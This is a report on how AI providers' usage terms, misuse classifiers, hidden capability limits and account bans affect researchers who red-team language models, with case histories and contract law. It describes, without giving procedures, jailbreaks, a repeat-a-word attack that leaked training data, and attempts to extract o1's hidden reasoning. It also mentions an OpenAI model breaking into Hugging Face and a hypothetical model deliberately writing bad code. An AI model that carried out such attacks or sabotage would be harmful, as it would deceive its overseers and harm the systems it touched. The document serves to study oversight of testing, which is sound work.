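A rival doesn't depend on the tested company for income, and it brings tests that the company didn't design. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither consistently made the other look bad, which is the obvious concern about testing by a competitor. OpenAI reported that Claude performed best in a test of conflicting instructions and that OpenAI's own grader had scored Claude unfairly. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4.

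The greater risk may be that companies testing each other are too lenient, since each knows that the other will publish next and both gain if customers are reassured. Ehsan warns that such an arrangement could raise barriers for smaller developers without making models much safer. Each company also chose which of its own tests to run and could have withdrawn the other's access. OpenAI said in the introduction to its report that its newer model, GPT-5, had already improved on several of the problems.

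Hiring a specialist evaluator doesn't guarantee independence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the independence of such evaluators while Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with them.

A tester's independence matters less when outsiders can check its work. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts of the sabotage scenario, so anyone can read what Gemini did and decide whether GPT-5.5 classified it correctly. Anthropic also released materials from the 2025 exercise for others to use. But to repeat those tests under the same conditions, researchers would need both companies to relax their safeguards again.

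## How are the terms enforced, and which researchers have been affected?

Providers enforce their usage terms mainly by acting against accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which does not report how many belonged to researchers.

### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

At that scale, most enforcement has to start with software. Providers run classifiers that check requests for signs of misuse and can respond before anyone looks at the account.

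The mildest response is to refuse the request or hand it to another model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that if a classifier flags a request to one of the Fable models or to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code reruns the request on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. In April 2026, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, similarly sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which was worse at coding and more likely to refuse security work, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

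If the flags continue, the provider may send a warning. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account. Ten students who share their university's account could therefore trigger a warning together, even if none of them would have done so alone. OpenAI warns customers about certain violations and may deactivate the account if they don't fix the problem by its deadline. Its reasons for deactivation include "circumventing security or access restrictions", which could describe a jailbreak.

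A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company "limit" a customer's access, for example by slowing it down, and Anthropic may suspend "any portion" of its services.

The two companies' contracts differ on what justifies a suspension and what the customer gets in return. OpenAI may have changed its wording since May 2025.

| | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's services agreement, May 2025 |
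|---|---|---|
| Suspension for misuse | Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or its users are breaking the rules | The customer "violates" the agreement or OpenAI's policies |
| Other grounds for suspension | Unpaid fees, a risk to the service, a legal ban, a material rise in costs, or the loss of a supplier | Unpaid fees, a legal requirement or a security emergency |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, but not necessarily beforehand | Reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, unless OpenAI reasonably needs to act at once |
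| Restoring access | Reasonable efforts to resume service after the customer cures the problem, "where curable" | Reasonable efforts to help restore access promptly once OpenAI verifies that the customer has resolved the problem |
| Losses from a suspension | Anthropic accepts no liability | General limits on liability apply |
| Termination for a material breach | 30 days' notice with details, unless the customer cures the breach in that time | Written notice, then 30 days to cure the breach |
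| Termination without a breach | Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | The termination clause gives OpenAI no such right |

The grounds for suspension matter most when a classifier is wrong. Suppose the student plays the code-word game without breaking any rule, but the classifier flags it as an attack. Anthropic may suspend the account if it reasonably believes the student broke the rules, so the student can be innocent and still have no complaint under the contract. OpenAI's terms require an actual violation, which gives a wrongly suspended student a better argument. But OpenAI still makes the first decision, and the student has to contest the suspension while locked out of the account.

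The thirty-day notice periods apply only to termination, so they protect testers less than they seem to. A provider can suspend an account on the first day and keep it suspended while the notice runs. Neither company's suspension clause requires the company to give a reason.

A breach that consists of testing is also hard to cure. A customer can pay an overdue bill or cancel a leaked API key, but a student who has already run five hundred jailbreaks can only promise to stop. Anthropic could accept that promise or decide that the breach is not curable.

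If one person breaks the rules on a university's account, OpenAI may ask the university to suspend that person, and may suspend them itself if the university is slow to act. When Anthropic puts a whole organization on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review.

Testers should keep copies of their data outside their provider account. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within thirty days of termination, but it may keep what it calls "Abusive Customer Content" and share information about it where reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. A tester who stored everything in the account could lose the results while OpenAI kept those it considered abusive. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation.

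### Appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their appeals processes on help pages, but their suspension clauses don't mention appeals. A person banned by Anthropic logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, while someone who has received only a warning can contest it by email. OpenAI sends an appeal link with its notice and also has a public form. The form asks for the user and organization IDs and any relevant context, where a researcher could explain the study. Neither company promises a decision by a particular date.

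In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reported losing access on June 5 to years of work and receiving an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not give a timeline. The thread shows how little the user could learn about the ban, but not whether the ban was wrong.

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
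|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4 percent to more than 10 percent. That could mean Anthropic makes more mistakes now or has become better at correcting them. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counted only 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, so most of the growth in bans is recent.

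These numbers can't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In 2026 there was about one appeal for every 29 bans, and many of the unappealed bans may have been of fake accounts whose owners opened new ones instead. The numbers are even less informative about researchers. If one in every 100,000 banned accounts had belonged to a safety tester, Anthropic would have banned 114 testers in six months without visibly changing the totals.

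Providers have reasons to keep their explanations of bans brief. They could not write a personal explanation for each of 63,000 bans a day, and an attacker who learns which prompt caused a ban can reword it. Providers could treat a tester with a university address and a written protocol differently, but only if they know about the protocol.

### The cases on record

A provider may act against people who are testing its model. Its software may also wrongly flag other security work as an attack, or correctly flag someone who is misusing the model. Only the first case is direct evidence that usage terms obstruct adversarial testing, although news reports often describe all three as crackdowns.

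| Date | Conduct | Action and stated reason | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing the provider's model** | | | | |
| From December 2023 | Reid Southen got Midjourney to reproduce film stills | Repeated bans, no reason given | No refunds | Strong for the bans, weaker for the motive |
| December 2023 | Users told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever | Warning of a possible breach of the terms | No reported bans | Strong |
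| September 2024 | Users tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning | Emails warning of a policy violation | Threatened loss of access | Strong |
| **Other security work** | | | | |
| Reported October 12, 2026 | A user tried a reverse-engineering tool with Codex | Ban | Unknown | Weak, the user's own post |
| October 23, 2026 | log4j reverse engineered a television | Ban for "Cyber Abuse" | Reinstated on November 3 with an apology | Strong |
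| Reported November 2, 2026 | A developer checked their own code for flaws | Warning for "Cyber Abuse" | Unknown | Weak, the developer's own post |
| **Misuse** | | | | |
| August 2026 | People ran a pro-Russia influence operation | Bans | Accounts closed | OpenAI's own account |

### Bans and warnings for testing a model

The clearest case is that of Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, as Marcus wrote at the time. Southen opened a new account and reported more results, and Midjourney banned him again. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, according to Marcus and Southen in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, and Midjourney kept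 the subscription fees.

Southen used only the word "screencap" and routine settings to produce images that closely resembled real films. A bypass clause would hardly cover that prompt, since it involved no jailbreak. But shortly before Christmas, Midjourney added a rule against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties. Testing whether a model copies films requires asking it for images that might be copies, so the new rule could cover the test itself.

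The accounts of these bans all come from Southen and people who worked with him. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes the suspensions as coming without warning or justification. His account is specific and was public within days, so there is little reason to doubt that the bans happened. Marcus and Southen infer from the timing that Midjourney wanted to suppress the findings. Midjourney could also have banned him because it thought he was knowingly generating other people's characters, but that explanation is less convincing because it gave him no reason for the bans.

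OpenAI responded more mildly to a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, who had told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever and found that it eventually began printing its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI then began flagging such requests as violations, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* describes a test in which the chatbot warned that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". Neowin found no explicit ban on such prompts in the terms.

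OpenAI had good reason to block a prompt that leaked private information, but the block made it harder for others to repeat the study. OpenAI also warned that trying to do so might breach its terms. Neither outlet reported that a researcher had lost an account.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and hid most of the model's reasoning. It emailed warnings to users who tried to uncover that reasoning. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, quotes the warning that "Additional violations of this policy may result in loss of access". Recipients included Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI. Figueroa said his warning came after a series of jailbreaks, Ars Technica reported. OpenAI has since included leaked reasoning in its public bounty, so testers can now be paid for reporting it.

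Three of the cases on record are therefore deliberate enforcement against model testing, and only Southen's led to bans. The repeated-word block is a borderline case because it was also an ordinary repair. Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access to Claude could be a fourth case, depending on which company's account is right. Jailbreakers who work in public sometimes post that a provider has banned them, but unless they include the provider's notice or a record of the account's activity, the post is weak evidence of why they were banned.

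Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, another chatbot company, during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. These cases add at least three suspensions to the total, though outsiders can't tell whether the suspensions were deliberate or mistakes.

### The television case

In the autumn of 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to have Claude Code or Codex read the built-in software of a household device. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, published by 404 Media on November 10, that people revived gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned and removed surveillance ads from their televisions. Users of both agents then began to run into blocks.

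The best-known affected researcher is a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. The fullest account of the case is 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). log4j used OpenAI's service to analyze a 2025 Samsung television and published the work on about October 21. On October 23, OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse", and log4j lost about $500 with it. log4j protested that the work was done locally on their own device and never involved looking for harmful vulnerabilities or writing exploits.

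Three days later the programmer Eric S. Raymond publicly attacked the AI companies' security policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

On November 3, eleven days after the ban, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and confirmed that it had fully restored access. OpenAI didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy in the email, but 凤凰网 interpreted the outcome as official approval for all reverse engineering that isn't malicious.

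OpenAI's email and Gogineni's statement are strong evidence that the ban was a mistake, but they don't show what triggered it. The ban came two days after log4j's post about the television, though the software may have reacted to something in the sessions, days or weeks earlier.

log4j was not testing an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's reverse-engineering clause protects only OpenAI's own services. The case matters to model testers because their prompts can look much worse. If OpenAI's software could mistake work on a television for an attack, it could easily do the same with a list of jailbreaks.

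Other users appear to have fared less well. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking user who reported on October 12 that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after an attempt to use the tool with Codex. On November 2, a week after Gogineni said a fix was coming, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning for a security review of their own code. As of November 10, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had affected.

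The evidence fits caution about cybercrime better than Koebler's view that big AI companies are protecting other big companies from customers who want control of their own devices. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted by VPNLab.io, said that every block he had seen on reverse engineering came from the "cyber" category. He thinks the filters err on the strict side because the companies are under pressure not to help criminals. OpenAI would also have had little reason to apologize to log4j if it had meant to protect Samsung. Koebler mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a decompiling tool, in the same context, but VPNLab.io notes that its developer attributed the closure to objections from other people in the field.

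Reports about Anthropic from the same weeks describe refusals, not bans. Cornelißen found that neither company officially prohibited reverse engineering. Claude's filters had been interrupting security professionals since at least April. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the practitioner Helton (2026) describes triggering Claude's new cybersecurity guardrails that month.

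False alarms also affect defenders and people who don't work in security. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with Claude. Claude refused many of the requests because the attack logs looked like an attack, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Vaughan describes a Codex user whom OpenAI's classifier flagged in April for tidying up a user interface. OpenAI's collaborators thanked the user for the report and said it would help tune the classifier.

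### Bans for misuse

The same systems also catch people whom the terms are meant to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russia operation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The users had hidden their location with VPNs and written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a think tank that passed off academic research under the wrong names. OpenAI also banned a user, possibly in China, who wanted help with plans and promotional material for a tool that would scan social networks for political and religious content, reportedly for a government client.

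These bans are a good reason to let providers act quickly and without a hearing. If OpenAI had to give an influence operation thirty days to fix its breach, the operation could keep posting during that time. But almost all the evidence comes from the companies, which publish detailed reports on the propagandists they catch and, at most, totals for everyone else they ban.

### What researchers reported in 2024

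In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared how seven companies enforced their usage policies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for their enforcement. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. A researcher whom Anthropic had suspended could therefore find no published way to appeal, although Anthropic counted tens of thousands of appeals in the second half of that year.

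Longpre and colleagues also drew on informal conversations with people who evaluated and attacked AI models. Researchers described several effects of not knowing what a company would tolerate:

- Many waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a method, then copied whatever that person had got away with.
- Some chose safer subjects, such as harmless prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more disturbing images.
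- Some shared their findings only with close contacts, which delayed warnings to the public and made the work harder to reproduce.
- Some believed that knowing an OpenAI employee helped them get into the company's access programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing.

Researchers whose paid accounts were suspended without a refund could also soon lose hundreds of dollars, and they had trouble opening new accounts because companies blocked their credit cards and email addresses. The loss goes beyond money, since a researcher may use the same account for several unrelated projects.

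Longpre and colleagues called their sample imperfect. It left out the people most likely to have been deterred, those who never started such research because they were afraid or had no access. The paper also has a bias in the other direction, because it argued for protecting researchers and several contributors had a personal interest in that protection. It is good evidence that some active testers had these fears in 2024, but not of how common the fears were.

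Its description of the companies is also nearly three years old. Anthropic now has an appeals form, and the providers run many more access programs. In their 2026 surveys, Davidson and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues read the companies' terms but did not ask researchers about their experiences.

### What nobody can count

The public cases overrepresent people with an audience. log4j was a known researcher whose complaint spread widely, and OpenAI reversed the ban. The Chinese-speaking user reported a similar ban eleven days earlier, and no one seems to have recorded the outcome. A graduate student with no following may never post about a ban, especially while an appeal is pending or if their supervisor hopes to join the provider's next testing program. OpenAI's publicity clause gives its business customers another reason to stay quiet.

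Studies that never began leave even less evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that most red teaming concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could attack on their own machines without risking an account. Deterrence could explain that pattern, but so could convenience, since open-weight models are easier to study and OpenAI's were widely used. By contrast, Brown was buying hardware to run open-weight models in 2026 because, he said, the big laboratories' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model".

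A better survey would have to reach researchers who abandoned their studies. It could anonymously ask a random sample of machine-learning researchers whether they had dropped or redesigned a study in the past two years, which provider it involved, and whether the reason was the terms, the cost or something else. University lawyers and ethics boards could also report the projects they had advised against.

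Companies also tolerate some violations. Longpre and colleagues described enforcement of OpenAI's policy as "often lax", and their paper cites about twenty studies that attacked released models, including some by the paper's co-authors. Researchers have continued to publish similar work. If providers had enforced every bypass clause literally, much of the published research on jailbreaks would have led to someone losing an account.

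Providers' tolerance of violations makes the terms less harmful than their wording suggests, but testers can't rely on it. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, failing to exercise a right or delaying its exercise does not waive it, so a lab that has jailbroken Claude for two years without consequences has no more permission than when it started. A provider can also ignore many studies and then act on one that embarrasses it. Midjourney banned Southen the day he posted his pictures, and researchers who saw this couldn't know which of their own results would get them banned.

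## How do blocks, hidden limits and suspensions distort test results?

Enforcement can spoil a study even when the researcher keeps the account. If a filter blocks some prompts, or a weaker model answers them, the results depend partly on the provider's safeguards, and readers may mistake those results for a measure of the model alone. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would weaken some of Claude's answers without telling the user.

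### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request in an Anthropic app, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

Anthropic treated a fourth subject differently. In the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks, it announced limits on help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them or designing specialized chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

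- It could change the request before the model read it.
- It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- It could train a small set of parameters that changes how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It worried about speeding up AI development, especially by companies with weaker safeguards. It also described the limits as a way to enforce its ban on building competing models.

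Researchers objected within hours, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

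Anthropic apologized on June 10 and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has included the new policy since June 11.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, partly accepts this reasoning, because attackers can learn from a notice which wording triggers the filter, and the provider then has to block a wider range of requests to compensate. But it concludes that secrecy was still the worse choice, because many more users would suspect that Anthropic had weakened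 their answers than the limits affected.

The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, but testers are still better off because they can count false alarms that are visible.

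### Why a hidden limit is worse than a block

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the success rate of an attack as an estimate of some quantity, such as how often a system gives in to a certain kind of attack. The estimate is valid only if the test measures that quantity. It also applies only to one configuration of the system, including its hidden instructions and other settings. A hidden limit changes the configuration without the tester's knowledge, so the test measures a different configuration from the one the tester intended. Repeating the test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

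A tester might want to know whether Fable deliberately writes bad training code when it objects to a project. Under the limits announced on June 9, the tester could not have told whether bad code came from the model's own reluctance, an ordinary mistake or Anthropic's intervention. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

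In cross-model testing, the error can spread to another company's results. Suppose a tester uses Fable to help build the system that trains an attacker model, then uses the attacker against Gemini. If Anthropic has secretly weakened Fable's help, the attacks may be less effective, making Gemini look safer than it is. A visible fallback could weaken the attacks just as much, but the tester would know and could use a different model.

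The hidden limits were narrow and probably did not affect the results of a tester who asked Fable for phishing emails, although the tester could not have confirmed this. The published evaluations discussed here report only visible refusals and fallbacks, so they do not show how much the hidden limits distorted results.

### Rare in ordinary traffic, common in a test

The rate of three requests in ten thousand is an average across all Claude traffic, including requests for help with letters, spreadsheets and ordinary programming. A test set of 500 questions about training large models could fall entirely within the restricted subject, and the average would then be almost useless for estimating how many of the 500 answers were weaker than they should have been.

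Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, found more visible fallbacks in its tests than Anthropic reported for ordinary use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes similar trouble at other evaluators, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that it continued with the next version.

| Requests | Share refused or involving a fallback | Reported by |
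|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fable 5 sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Tasks in a general intelligence index | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line | 20.9% | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Anthropic's own attempts to elicit misuse | Over half | Anthropic |
| SRE Bench, with Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | Vals AI |

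Some evaluators counted tasks and others counted conversations, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the share was highest in the tests closest to the subjects that the classifiers screen for, and adversarial testers deliberately choose prompts on those subjects.

Fallbacks can also greatly affect a score. Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused. The combined score was 93.18 percent. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56 percent and Fable dropped from second place to ninety-fourth. The same change lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index by less than a quarter of a point, so a broad average can almost completely hide a serious problem in one subject.

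Fable 5.1's SRE Bench results give three quite different scores, depending on how tasks that fell back to two older Claude models are counted. With those models' help, Fable passed 60 of 262 tasks, or 22.9 percent. If all 195 tasks with a fallback count as failures, it passed 28, or 10.7 percent. If those tasks are excluded, it passed 28 of 67, or about 42 percent. Only the last score describes Fable alone, but it may be too high if the classifiers removed the harder tasks.

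A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model sometimes refused well into a biology analysis, even a harmless one. A tester who records only "failed" couldn't tell these refusals from tasks the model finished but got wrong.

### When a suspension cuts the test short

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that the temporary export restrictions on the two models began on June 12, three days after the launch. They cut short any study then under way. A ban on an individual account likewise cuts short one tester's data collection.

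Suppose a tester plans 1,000 attacks on a model and loses access after 600, of which 90 succeeded. The observed success rate is 90 out of 600, or 15 percent. But the tester wanted the rate for all 1,000 attacks, and nobody knows how the other 400 would have turned out:

- If all 400 had failed, the rate would be 90 out of 1,000, or 9 percent.
- If all 400 had succeeded, it would be 490 out of 1,000, or 49 percent.

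The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40 percent of the attacks are missing. An ordinary margin of error would give a narrower range, about 12 to 18 percent, but only by assuming that the 600 completed attacks are a random sample of the whole set.

If the tester runs all 1,000 attacks on a second model and 200 succeed, its rate is 20 percent. The tester can't rank the two models without further assumptions, even though the second looks easier to break, because 20 percent falls within the first model's possible range of 9 to 49 percent. The first model would have the lower rate only if fewer than 110 of its 400 missing attacks (27.5 percent) had succeeded.

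Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the order of the attacks. If the tester shuffled them, the missing attacks should resemble the completed ones, and a jump from 15 to 27.5 percent would be very unlikely. If the tester began with simple tricks and saved the strongest jailbreaks for last, such a jump would be quite possible. The provider may even have suspended the account because the tester had reached the dangerous attacks, in which case the missing results matter most.

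The tester can also compare the models on the 600 attacks that both received, which is fair but limited to those attacks.

Usage terms can leave a model with no result on a benchmark. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

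### Testing the model or testing the product

A tester may want to know how the model itself behaves, or how well the whole product resists attack, including its filters and account controls. A block affects these two tests differently. Suppose a filter stops 300 of 1,000 jailbreaks and 140 of the other 700 succeed. The attack success rate is 14 percent against the whole product and 20 percent among the attacks that reached the model. Nobody knows how the model would have answered the 300 that were blocked.

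Providers can reasonably argue that tests should assess the whole product, since customers never use the model without its filters and an attack that a filter stops does no harm. When Anthropic tried to elicit misuse with the production safeguards on, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. A tester who excluded every blocked request would leave this protection out of the results.

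A provider could extend the argument to suspensions by counting the 400 attacks that were never sent, because the account was closed after 600, as failures. The attack success rate against the product in the earlier example would then be 9 percent. That figure is correct for an attacker who has one account and gives up, but it could greatly understate what a determined attacker would achieve. The distillation networks had thousands of accounts and replaced the ones they lost, while a tester who obeys the terms stops at the first ban.

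The model's own behavior matters because the filters don't always provide the same protection. The provider relaxes some of them for vetted users in verification programs and can retune them at any time, and someone could steal the model's parameters. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that Fable 5 scored 54.8 percent on a software engineering test after Anthropic restored access, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributed the drop mainly to a new cybersecurity classifier, which sent more harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The score on a separate test of professional work hardly changed. A reader who saw only the model's name would not know that the two software scores came from different products.

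Anthropic tested its agents' resistance to attack only on Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's extra safeguards, to separate the model's own responses from the effects of those safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls this a mistake, because the public uses Fable. Testing is worthwhile both with and without the safeguards, but a comparison between companies has to use the same kind of test for each. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing the two to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Comparing Claude behind its filters with an open-weight model that has none is fair only if the question is which complete system is safer.

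### What a report should disclose

Readers can work out which system a tester measured if the report includes a few details about access:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Account type and route of access | By default, Fable's API refuses a flagged request, while the apps pass it to another model |
| Exact model name and fallback setting | A score under one name may include another model's answers |
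| Blocks, refusals and fallbacks for each model, with any stated reasons | Readers can recalculate the score with these counted as failures or left out |
| Dates of every run | Providers change their filters without changing the model's name |
| Exemptions and relaxed safeguards | Ordinary users may not get the same answers |
| Attacks planned, completed and missing, and their order | Readers can work out the range of possible results after an interruption |

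Test dates need to be exact, because a study that ran from Fable 5's launch to June 12 could have encountered both the hidden and the visible limits. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would have 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, so results from the two versions may differ even where their underlying abilities are the same.

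Claude Code recorded each fallback to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so evaluators who read only the answers could miss it. With the API, testers can leave the automatic fallback off and save the reason for each refusal. Leaving it off also prevents a study that compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 from counting some of Opus's answers as Fable's.

Some published studies already report failures carefully. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which attacked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gives each model's exact API name and reports how often the attacker model failed to write a usable attack against it. It leaves these cases out of the success rate because they don't show that the target resisted anything. Leaving them out is right, but if the attacker fails mostly on the most harmful scenarios, the remaining ones may make the target look safer than it is. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*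 (2026) goes further and keeps separate records of its excluded pilots, connection checks and two runs that failed before producing any output.

Full disclosure could help attackers if it included the prompts that got past a filter. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by publishing their methods and scores but withholding the attacks, and they keep the underlying evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. They tested only open-weight models. Testers of closed models can handle prompts the same way, but OpenAI's publicity clause may still make it hard for them to report a suspension.

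## Can a provider enforce these terms in court?

A provider can close an account based on its own reading of the terms. To collect money from a tester or get an order for the tester to stop, it has to convince an arbitrator or a judge. Henderson and Lemley (2025) reported in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of their terms. Henderson and Lemley think the developers have good reason not to seek either.

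### Did the tester agree, and what did the provider lose?

Most US courts enforce online terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, looks at how the customer accepted them. Terms that the customer must click to accept are binding, but a link somewhere on the page is not enough. Sign-in pages that mention the terms beside the button fall in between, and in 2025 Henderson and Lemley put ChatGPT's and Claude's sign-in pages in this middle category. An API customer who clicked "I agree" can hardly argue that they didn't consent.

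The provider's case is weaker against someone who never opened an account. In 2024 a federal court held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in. A tester who attacks a shop's chatbot as an anonymous visitor could make a similar argument about the model provider's terms.

Proving a loss is harder than proving consent. Contract damages compensate the injured side for its loss, but a student who gets Claude to leak the secret "marmalade" a thousand times has paid for all thousand requests, so Anthropic might win only a token sum. Anthropic could argue that the published results drove customers away, but the student would answer that they left because the model leaks secrets. A rival that trains a chatbot on Claude's replies could take sales from Anthropic, though Henderson and Lemley expect even that loss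 to be difficult to calculate.

A provider that wants an injunction usually has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy, though it doesn't have to calculate its loss. An injunction would add little to banning the tester's account unless the tester keeps coming back under new names.

### Arbitration, caps and other people's claims

The contracts also limit what each side can recover and where it can bring a claim. The OpenAI column below uses the May 2025 wording. ConductAtlas found the same liability cap and mandatory arbitration in the 2026 version.

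| | OpenAI's services agreement | Anthropic's commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, but not if the customer broke the use restrictions | Excluded |
| Cap on damages | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Twelve months' fees |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Claims related to a breach, the customer's applications, or its inputs and outputs | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to a breach of the usage policy, product terms or use restrictions |
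| Cap on that cover | None | None |
| Arbitration | In San Francisco or remotely, after 60 days of informal talks | In San Francisco or Dublin, after 45 days |
| Injunctions from a court | To stop unauthorized use, abuse or infringement of intellectual property | Open to both sides |

Suppose the student spent $400 with each company over the past year. If Anthropic sued for breach of contract, it could recover at most $400, and no lost profits. OpenAI could claim lost profits, because its use restrictions include the ban on bypassing safeguards, but it could still recover at most $400 unless the student had committed "willful misconduct".

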